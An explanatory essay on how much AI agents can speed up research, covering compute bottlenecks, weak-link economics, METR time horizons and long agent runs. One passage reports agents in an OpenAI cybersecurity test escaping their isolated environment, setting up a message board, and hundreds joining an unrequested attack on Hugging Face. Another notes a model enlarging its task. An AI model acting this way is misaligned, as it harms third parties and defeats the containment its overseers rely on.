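In a thread about *Slow corporations* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the scarce input is experiments on models nearly as large as the best existing ones, rather than compute in general. Training runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so companies may not be able to run many more of these large experiments than they could ten years ago. If so, the ten-millionfold growth in compute is weak evidence of what would happen if researchers became 50 times as fast.

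Another commenter supported this by quoting an interview with the AI researcher Sholto Douglas. Douglas said that many researchers have long lists of ideas, and the hard part is choosing among them with poor information, because a change that helps a small model can harm a large one. The commenter guessed that developers usually test new methods with at least 1% of the compute they eventually plan to use.

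Greenblatt replied that he did not fully understand this view and had little confidence in his answer. He found it implausible that experiments much smaller than the largest models, but still very large in absolute terms, would teach researchers so little. Even if they did teach so little, a company could aim for a smaller model. He estimated that AutomatedCorp would need a little over four years of algorithmic progress to make up for training with a thousandth of the compute, and that it could make that progress in about three months at 20 times the normal pace. He also doubted that old lessons stop applying, since developers still use methods from much smaller models, such as the transformer design behind today's language models. His critic accepted that aiming smaller might work, but doubted that anyone could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2, a 2019 model that was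 too weak to show whether the idea was any good. Greenblatt's plan depends on the smaller model being large enough for the important effects to appear, and the thread doesn't settle whether it would be.

A further objection is that today's laboratories have adapted to today's ratio of staff to chips. SlowCorp would do badly largely because it suddenly has half a billion chips and only a week to use them, which is too short for an ordinary training run. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have developed training runs that finish in a day and automated much more of its testing. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by much less. The growth in compute that Greenblatt relies on happened gradually, so the field had time to adjust. His factor of 20 depends on how badly SlowCorp does, so it would be smaller if SlowCorp did better. The commenter who raised this objection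 could not imagine the better-adapted company clearly enough to suggest a number.

Another commenter thought Greenblatt had compared the wrong companies. Training, like writing text, doesn't go ten times as fast on ten times as many chips, so SlowCorp has slow computing as well as slow staff. The commenter suggested a fairer version, in which 200,000 chips run for 50 years and the staff come in for one four-hour session each year. They would find a year's results waiting each time, and would probably get more done than the original SlowCorp. Greenblatt answered that readers should ignore any such difference and imagine that SlowCorp's chips are 50 times as fast. The commenter agreed in principle, but found this hard to do without also imagining faster networks, deliveries and access to websites. Greenblatt thought those made little difference to a year of AI research.

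In the revised version, AutomatedCorp's researchers have the equivalent of 50 days to think before they see the result of a one-day experiment. One commenter suspected that thinking longer about an experiment's design soon brings much less benefit, because researchers acquire good judgement mostly by seeing how experiments turn out. This is the most damaging objection to the factor of 20, since it applies to speed, where the nominal gain is largest, and better coordination among the copies would not remove it. Greenblatt's estimate still shows what someone would have to believe to expect a very fast acceleration, but its accuracy as a prediction depends on how much researchers can learn between one result and the next.

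### Weak links in the economy

Economists have a more general version of Amdahl's law. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe the economy as a set of tasks that cannot fully replace one another. They call them weak links, because the scarcest task does most to limit total output. In its simplest form their model is:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of each task that gets done, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. For example, if a bakery has two tasks, mixing and baking, and σ is one half, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). With two units of each task, the bakery's output is 1. If baking stays at two units, output cannot exceed 2, however much mixing gets done.

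Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share c of all costs, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ)). When σ is one half, this factor is 1/(1 − c), the same limit that Amdahl's law gives for an infinitely fast worker. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise total output by about 2%. Doing the same for half of all paid labour, which makes up a third of the economy, would raise it by 50%.

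At their preferred σ of 0.3, the limits are tighter still, and the gain from that third of the economy falls below 20%. At 0.75, output would more than triple. Much of the disagreement about the economic effects of AI therefore depends on the value of σ, which is hard to measure and may change once businesses reorganise around cheap cognitive work.

The share of tasks that machines can do matters even more. If machines became infinitely good at 95% of tasks and people kept the rest, output would rise about 3.6 times with σ at 0.3, and growth would eventually slow to the pace at which people get better at the remaining 5%. The model allows growth without limit only when no weak links remain. As an example of a remaining link, Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, even though computers can invert matrices,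 a standard algebra operation, at enormous speed.

The past offers some support for this. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks, American businesses would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. In the terms of Amdahl's law, raising p did far more than raising s. The estimate is shaky, since they used ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines had taken over in each year, which they call a heroic measurement. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the estimated loss is still 57%.

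Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the gap between economists' and AI optimists' forecasts to weak links. Some critics accept much of the economists' reasoning but still expect far faster change. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers, because it assumes machines will take over tasks much sooner.

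Jones also points out that weak links may speed up the dangers of AI while they slow down its benefits. An attacker needs to break only one of the links that must all hold for a company to deliver a product. An agent that is superhuman at software and mediocre at everything else might therefore add little to economic growth but still be able to do great damage to the financial system.

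## What agents achieve when left running for hours or days

Greenblatt's imaginary AutomatedCorp does 50 years of research in one year because its agents keep making useful progress for as long as they run. Real agents can also run for days, but some make little progress after the first evening of a week-long run.

### Why a longer run can go wrong

Mistakes build on each other. Suppose every step of a job depends on the one before, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If nothing catches its mistakes, it gets through 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, and through 500 steps less than 1% of the time. If a test catches nine out of ten mistakes in time for the agent to fix them immediately, its chance of finishing 500 steps with no uncorrected mistakes rises to 61%. How long it makes sense to let an agent run therefore depends heavily on how soon it discovers its mistakes.

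An agent also runs out of context. At GPT-6 Astra's speed of 52 tokens a second, it would fill a million-token context in under five and a half hours, and sooner if it also reads files and test results. The software around the model then usually replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. The summary can omit important details, as it did when some of Fujimura's agents mistook old restart messages for new ones. An agent might likewise forget that it tried an approach two days earlier and try it again.

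The most damaging mistake an agent can make is to misread its assignment, because a fast agent then gets further and further from what its user wanted. The blogger TheZvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user asked for and tends to enlarge its task along the way. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a more serious case from July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it over six days, and about 700 of them, without being asked to, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

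OpenAI's count of agent-workdays includes such hours in full. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives a newer figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5. Part of this elevenfold increase must come from running copies in parallel, since 5.7 eight-hour workdays is nearly 46 hours, more than one agent can work in a day. The success rate rose much less. OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a human two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March.

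### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take to do the task, not by how long the agent runs.

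To find it, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps, so one might finish a 12-hour task in two or three hours. Another might run all week and fail at something that takes a person twenty minutes. The parts of a long task must also depend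 on each other. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, whereas fixing a complicated program in which every repair uncovers a new fault can be a single task of many hours.

The values in the table come from METR (2026) and, for Claude Opus 4.6, from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
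|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The last interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR can only put an upper limit on a model's ability if the model fails some tasks. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because as of January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. From May, it warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable.

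METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That puts progress at the top of the range that Cotra, who now works at METR, gave in January, when she forecast that the length would likely be 15 to 40 hours by the end of 2026.

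The tasks behind the older values are cleaner than most jobs, because they come with clear instructions and a program can score the result. The people METR timed knew no more about each project than a new employee would, so they probably took longer than someone familiar with it. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. He objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and that its tasks rarely involve working with others, using scarce resources carefully or facing consequences for mistakes. These are good reasons not to treat a 12-hour horizon as a day and a half of work in a real job. They matter less for comparisons between models, because unrealistic tasks cannot by themselves explain how the horizon grew from minutes to hours on much the same tests.

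### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of why success falls with length in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that each extra minute of human work in a task brings the same risk that the agent will make a fatal mistake. Its success rate then decays as a radioactive material does:

success = 2^(−t/h)

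Here t is the time the task takes a human and h is the 50% horizon. An agent with a five-hour horizon would complete half of all five-hour tasks, a quarter of ten-hour tasks and an eighth of fifteen-hour tasks. Setting success to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h, so the agent's 80% horizon would be a little over an hour and a half. Its 99% horizon would be about four minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 does not fit Ord's formula. On METR's original set of tasks it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, from which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a length at which the formula predicts 94% success. METR's wide margin of error doesn't easily explain the gap, since even the bottom of the interval for the 50% horizon, 1 hour 50 minutes, would predict 35 minutes. The formula also overestimates GPT-5's 80% horizon, predicting 44 minutes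 from a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, while *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes a measured value of 25 minutes.

Both agents fail at short tasks more often than a constant risk of failure would imply, but their success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the two values for Opus 4.5, gives the model a 31% chance of success on tasks four times as long as its horizon, while Ord's formula gives 6%. METR had too few tasks of that length to make the 31% reliable.

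A likely reason is that length is only part of what makes a task hard for an agent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the chance of success depended only on length, as in Ord's formula, GPT-5 would succeed in all six attempts on no more than about 7% of these tasks and fail in all six on no more than 5%. Ord's formula might still describe each kind of task separately, with a much higher risk per minute for some kinds than for others. Combining the different kinds would produce the flatter curve that METR measures.

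How much an operator gains from running more copies depends on why the model fails. If failures were random and each copy had a 50% chance of success, at least one of five copies would succeed 97% of the time, and the operator would only have to recognise which one. If the model can't do half of the tasks at all, five copies will complete no more tasks than one. A long project that contains a single step the model can't do can stall there for the rest of the run.

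### Eleven days on Bun

Agents have nevertheless completed some very large jobs. In one, they ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port of 535,496 lines took 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

Half a million lines in eleven days is about 2,000 lines an hour, day and night. At roughly ten tokens a line, one copy of GPT-6 Astra could generate that much code in 29 hours, so output speed cannot explain why the work took eleven days. Presumably the agents spent most of the time reading the old code, reasoning about the new code, running it and repairing it.

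A port suits agents unusually well because the old program defines what the new one must do. An engineer can run the same tests on both versions and compare the results. Rust's compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the computer, also catches many memory errors before any test begins. An agent can therefore learn of a mistake within minutes, before building a week's work on it. Much of the work can also be split by file, so in METR's terms it is closer to thousands of short tasks than to one enormous task.

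A port can pass every test and still run slowly or crash in a situation that no test covers. Calculating a speed-up factor from the 11 days would also require a comparable time for a human team.

### Eighty-eight hours on Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's agents had no older version to compare their work with when they took on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids like water and air flow. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity in it becoming infinite. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had taken 88 hours to produce a proof that this can happen. Translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and checking it took another 17 hours, bringing the total to less than four and a half days.

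The proof applies to a fluid driven by a smooth outside force. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, accepts versions of the problem with such a force. But most people use "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean the case with no outside force, which the proof doesn't cover. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million each on average. If they all ran the whole time, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, not far below the speed of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI used an unreleased model that may well be faster, but the agents still seem to have spent much of their time writing and little waiting, as expected in pure mathematics. In total they ran for up to 880,000 hours, or 440 working years for one person.

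The 88 hours do not include the earlier work that showed the problem was ready to be solved. Two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed a method for proving breakdown under a rough force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge then spent about a year extending it to smooth forces with the help of Claude and Codex, and published proofs for two related systems of equations the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress, while OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his Codex prompts. Either way, a company should not expect 10,000 agents to solve a problem in four days when nobody is close to solving it.

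Long arguments by AI are hard to trust because one bad step on page 12 can invalidate everything after it, up to page 166. Lean dealt with this danger by accepting only steps that follow from what came before. It cannot check whether the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant, so people have to compare the two. In late September they had not finished, although they had already had about four times as long as the agents. The first two papers by other researchers took the construction as given and studied what it depends on, so they neither confirmed nor refuted it. The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled", but described its own evaluation as deliberately unhurried.

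### Six days on an open research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. No test or proof checker could score the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own running costs, and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

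The agents handled all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. Nine of the eleven researchers who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1.

The agent working on personas had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, having tried only the first and seen some encouraging results. Within ten hours, both agents had given up their most ambitious ideas because of small experiments that were too weak to be conclusive. The paper on tables concluded from a few failed signals that none could work, which Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called "a huge leap".

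Neither agent fundamentally changed course in the five and a half days that followed. The agent working on tables put its draft through ten rounds of AI review, and each ended in a weak rejection. It responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. At the original 120-hour deadline, the organisers gave both agents another 24 hours. The personas agent spent nine of those hours testing a new method, which failed. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

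This failure differs from the slow build-up of small mistakes. The agents fixed their technical errors and reported negative results honestly, but they could not tell that a result was too thin to publish and would not start again. They would probably have spent a seventh day adding more caveats.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Still, the AI reviews had raised many of the same faults, and when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, it went wrong in almost all the same ways. Stronger models have come out since, so the experiment is better evidence of how a long run can fail than of what the best agents can do today.

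An agent can also do well by lowering its aim. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in August a member of Anthropic's staff with no mathematical training asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain special points of a function all lie on one line. Claude generated over 600 ideas and coordinated about 60 other agents. It didn't prove the full hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the points lie on the line, up from a previous record of about 42%. (TheZvi wrote in *AI #196* in November that Claude and Alpöge had since proved the hypothesis itself.) A partial result in mathematics has a clear value and Lean can check it, but the agents in the NeurIPS experiment had to judge for themselves whether the smaller question was still worth answering.

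Gusev and Bernal Neira got better results from even vaguer instructions. They gave groups of agents a topic, papers and tools, and told them to make "real, correct, useful progress" without stopping. Within weeks, the agents had produced paper drafts and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific errors in the part they have checked, but they expect a full review to take months. They think much of the output is ordinary, incremental research, which requires less judgement from an agent than a paper for a top conference.

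### How often people have to step in

Most jobs that researchers give to agents are smaller than writing a conference paper and less clearly defined than porting software. In its September report on research acceleration, OpenAI found that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had still needed human intervention. Intervening takes a few minutes in the afternoon, but an agent that needs help at night must wait or guess.

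OpenAI estimated that agents completed 35% of tasks of this length without help by October, up from 13% in March. Some of that improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. The success rate varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

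These figures allow another rough test of Ord's formula, in which doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The formula predicts that a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours will fall to 21% on tasks of four to eight hours, but OpenAI found 35%. It predicts that the 23% rate in March will fall to 5%, but OpenAI found 13%. As in METR's tests, success falls more slowly with length than a constant risk of failure would imply, although the longer tasks may also have been of a different kind.

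Agents fail at half of these three-hour tasks, yet METR credits the best models with tasks that take a working week. Part of the difference arises because the two organisations base task lengths on different people's working time. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that an expert may need as little as a tenth of the time that METR's outsiders take. A 40-hour task on METR's scale could then take someone at OpenAI four hours, and the two results would nearly agree.

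Naam estimates the 80% horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that agents complete 80% of the time, for real internal tasks. After allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, he puts it at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates that extend METR's earlier trend are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that charts of that trend badly overstate what agents can do at work. For someone who wants to leave an agent alone overnight, the 80% horizon is a more useful guide than one at a lower success rate, and it is still very short.

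### Small budgets and large ones

METR saw an early form of this problem in 2024. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk and colleagues, gave agents and human experts seven machine-learning engineering problems, each scored numerically. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agents. The agents could test solutions more than ten times as fast, but the experts gained more from extra time. Both groups split the 32 hours across several attempts, so the result reflects repeated attempts more than one long run.

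Those agents are long out of date, but METR has since found a similar pattern with newer ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value until the budget passes that point. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, and METR estimated that each further 1% reduction would take about 16 hours of human work, at a cost of roughly $2,500.

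Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved nothing that survived careful checking, GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR regards its estimate of the human cost as very uncertain, so the exact crossing point means little. Prime Intellect, a company, reports that its agents beat a human baseline on the speedrun by running a large automated search of training settings. A bigger budget may help more when agents can use it to try thousands of variations and pick the best by timing them.

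METR's November tests also included research tasks that were not timed in this way. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have used reinforcement learning to make models much better at code and mathematics, where a computer can score each attempt immediately. It is harder to use this method to train models to choose a research direction, because evidence of whether the choice was good may take months to arrive.

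## How AI systems learn from experience, and how long each cycle takes

A research agent that picks a poor direction can learn from the mistake only if it sees the result and the lesson is still available for the next project. Where the lesson is stored determines how soon it becomes useful and which copies of the agent can use it.

| Where the lesson ends up | What goes in | Which copies benefit | Time before it is useful |
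|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Whatever the agent reads and does during the task | One, until the task ends | Seconds |
| Stored files | Notes, code and results from earlier tasks | Any copy that receives the files | Until the next task |
| Weights of a model in use | Users' reactions to its work | All copies, after the update | Hours |
| Weights of a new model | Text, practice tasks and some user data | All copies of the new model | Months |

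### Notes and files

If kitchen staff tell an agent that last night's loaf was too salty, it can cut the salt within seconds, but a copy working on another recipe doesn't benefit from that feedback. GPT-6 Astra's context holds 1,050,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That is about as much text as eight novels.

If the agent saves the remark in a file, other copies can use it too. But files take up context whenever an agent reads them, and they may be wrong or out of date.

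In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this kind of experience helps. They gave five agents small machine-learning tasks, such as forecasting traffic or finding the equation behind noisy data. The tasks were grouped into nine families of three to five related tasks, and the agents had 30 minutes for each task. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from task to task, while another started afresh every time.

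Qin and colleagues scored solutions out of 100 and averaged each agent's best score so far over the half hour, so a good solution counted for more the earlier it came. Experience raised this average for all five agents, by about 21 points each for Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7.5 for Claude Opus 5, 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3 for GPT-5.4.

Most of the gain came from a quicker start. An agent scored zero until it had a working solution, and Kimi K3 produced one about nine minutes sooner with its old files. At its usual final score of 73, an extra nine minutes out of thirty adds about 22 points, enough to explain its whole gain. On average, the experienced copies led by 24 points a quarter of the way through and by about one point at the deadline.

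The advantage mostly disappeared under stricter comparisons. When Qin and colleagues compared equal numbers of solutions from the two copies, only Sonnet 4.6 kept a substantial lead (6.5 points). When they excluded the time before the first working solution and also subtracted that solution's score, no agent had a lead. Experience helped the agents get started, but they showed no sign of being better at improving the solutions they already had.

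Sonnet 4.6 was also the only agent whose final solutions were clearly better with experience, by 7.6 points on average. Its median gain was only 1.3 points, so a few tasks must account for much of the average gain. Every agent except GPT-5.6 Sol had only one pair of runs per family.

Notes can also make agents perform worse. In a separate test on energy forecasting, agents started each task with only written summaries of earlier experiments. Summaries from relevant tasks improved the first solutions of three agents, compared with summaries from unrelated tasks, but lowered their average performance over the half hour. Some very specific notes led Sonnet 4.6 to stick with a weaker type of forecasting model.

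An agent that has worked for months would have far more notes, both good and bad, than these agents did. On the artificial tasks in the study, experience helped four of the five agents more on each later task than on the first, which suggests that useful experience can accumulate. Nobody knows yet whether this continues over hundreds of tasks.

### Updating a model while people use it

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, changes the weights of its models several times a day. Its Tab model predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains the model on which suggestions users accept and reject.

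In a simplified version of the method, the model earns 0.75 points if the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 if the user rejects it, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion is therefore worth showing only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users thus accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and dismissed far fewer.

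This kind of training needs fresh data because it estimates how a small change to the current model would affect its score. After an update, the old data come from a model that is no longer in use, so Cursor must deploy the new version, watch what users do with it and train again. Jain says the whole cycle takes one and a half to two hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so even a short cycle yields a lot of data.

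Cursor updates Composer, its programming agent, in a cycle that takes about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns billions of tokens of user interactions into scores, adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version for unexpected faults and releases it. In a comparison between versions, users of the updated version kept its edits 2.3% more often and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains are modest, but every user gets them at once, including those who gave no feedback.

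Most users currently respond to Composer within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks and users to return only every few hours or less often. The feedback will then be more informative, because users will be judging finished work, but it will come later.

Live updates haven't replaced larger rounds of training. Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same openly available model as Composer 2, using more training and harder practice tasks.

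Frequent updates can cause new lessons to overwrite old ones, which researchers call forgetting. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied models that predict maintenance needs at Bosch as it introduced 25 product configurations over five years. The models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the old ones, and there was too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain from scratch. Methods designed to limit forgetting reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives.

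Google researchers have tried giving language models a sleep-like phase, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. The model stops taking in text for a while and moves what it recently learned into new, slower-changing weights, leaving the old ones in place. It then practises on examples it generated itself. In one test, a model learned to translate into several unfamiliar languages, one after another, with almost no loss of ability in the earlier ones.

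Another group let a model edit its own weights without ordinary training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that this took a few hours on a single chip and that the best edit raised the model's accuracy on maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But the model submitted an edit in only three of the eight sessions reported for that part of the study. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on each other. Nobody has yet replicated the result.

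### Waiting for a new model

Developers can put far more into a newly trained model. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5's training data as public internet text, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. The training data may also include user feedback, bug reports and data that users have agreed to share. A lesson from one user's project may therefore reach the next model, but only if it is included in the training data and influences the model enough during training.

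Training also involves many shorter runs. *AgentJet* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement-learning experiments in which one run lasts hours to days. An agent may use many tools before it gets any score, so each attempt takes much longer than answering a single question.

New models now come out every couple of months. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra 56 days later, on 3 September. GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later, on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

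Models take in new information more slowly than their release dates suggest. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, but its training data ran only 18 days later, to 18 May instead of 30 April. Its newest data was already six months old at release. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists the same training data cutoff, January 2026, for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The delay can be shorter. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives May 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July.

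A model that can search the web can look up what happened after its training ended, but it can't pick up new skills as easily that way. If programmers spend the summer learning to use a new tool well, an agent may read their advice and still make beginner's mistakes.

Competition between companies makes the turnover look even faster. OpenAI's GPT-4 led a general index of AI capabilities for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks. This median does not measure the length of one learning cycle, because the leaders come from different companies and one company's model does not inherit what a rival's model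 learned from its users.

### How many updates fit into a year

An agent learns step by step when each attempt uses the result of the one before. If a result arrives after d hours and an update takes u hours, the largest number of these dependent updates in a year is:

8,760 / (d + u)

An AI system that waits an hour for each result and then takes an hour to update can update 4,380 times a year, but only about four times if each result takes 90 days.

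| Kind of learning | One full cycle (d + u) | Dependent updates a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | 4,380 to 5,840 |
| Composer | about 5 hours | about 1,750 |
| Bread, each loaf based on the last | about 14 hours | about 625 |
| A trial with a result after 90 days | 90 days and an hour | about 4 |

When feedback is slow, faster updating barely helps. In the 90-day example, cutting the update from a week to an hour raises the number of learning cycles per year from 3.8 to 4.1. An agent that thinks a thousand times as fast would still get feedback only about four times a year.

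Running more copies of an AI system doesn't let it update more often. If a hundred copies each run a 90-day trial at the same time, they design all the trials with the same knowledge and get all the results on the same day. The extra data don't make later updates come sooner, but they do make the next one more reliable. For example, averaging a hundred times as many independent measurements cuts the random error to a tenth.

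More users, or more copies of a system serving them, shorten the learning cycle when part of the wait is for enough data. A service with a hundredth of Tab's users would need about a hundred times as long to collect the same number of reactions. Adding users or copies stops helping once the wait is for an outcome that can't be observed sooner, such as whether a repaired program still works months later.

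The formula counts updates but doesn't measure how much a system learns from each one. One discovery that leads a laboratory to abandon its whole approach may matter more than a thousand small adjustments to Tab.

### Ways to shorten the wait

Laboratories can lose less time by overlapping trials. A laboratory whose trials take 90 days can start a new one every week and, after the first three months, get a result every week. It then gets 52 results a year instead of four, which is very useful for comparing separate ideas. But each new trial can use only the results of trials that started at least 13 weeks earlier, so a series of discoveries that each depend on the previous one is no faster.

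Developers use the same technique in reinforcement learning when they let copies of an agent keep attempting tasks while the model's weights are being updated. Fu and colleagues mention a system called AReaL that works this way and speeds up training on search tasks three to five times. Some of its training data therefore come from slightly older versions of the model, the staleness that Cursor tries to avoid.

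A system can update sooner if it uses an early indicator instead of waiting for the final result. A trial whose indicator appears after a week allows about 52 updates a year. Similarly, a cook can judge how well dough has risen after three hours instead of waiting for the finished loaf. But the early indicator may not predict the final result. Extra yeast makes dough rise well but can make the bread taste worse, so the cook should still bake some of the promising doughs and a few of the unpromising ones to check the early judgement.

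Sometimes a model can predict the result before there is any indicator. Jain describes a filter in GitHub Copilot, another programming assistant, that seems to have used 11 pieces of information to estimate how likely a user was to accept a suggestion. If the estimate was below 15%, Copilot didn't show the suggestion. Such predictions take almost no computation and arrive at once, but they can be badly wrong about anything unlike the cases the model learned from. An agent that searches thousands of options for the highest predicted score is also likely to find the ones the model overrates.

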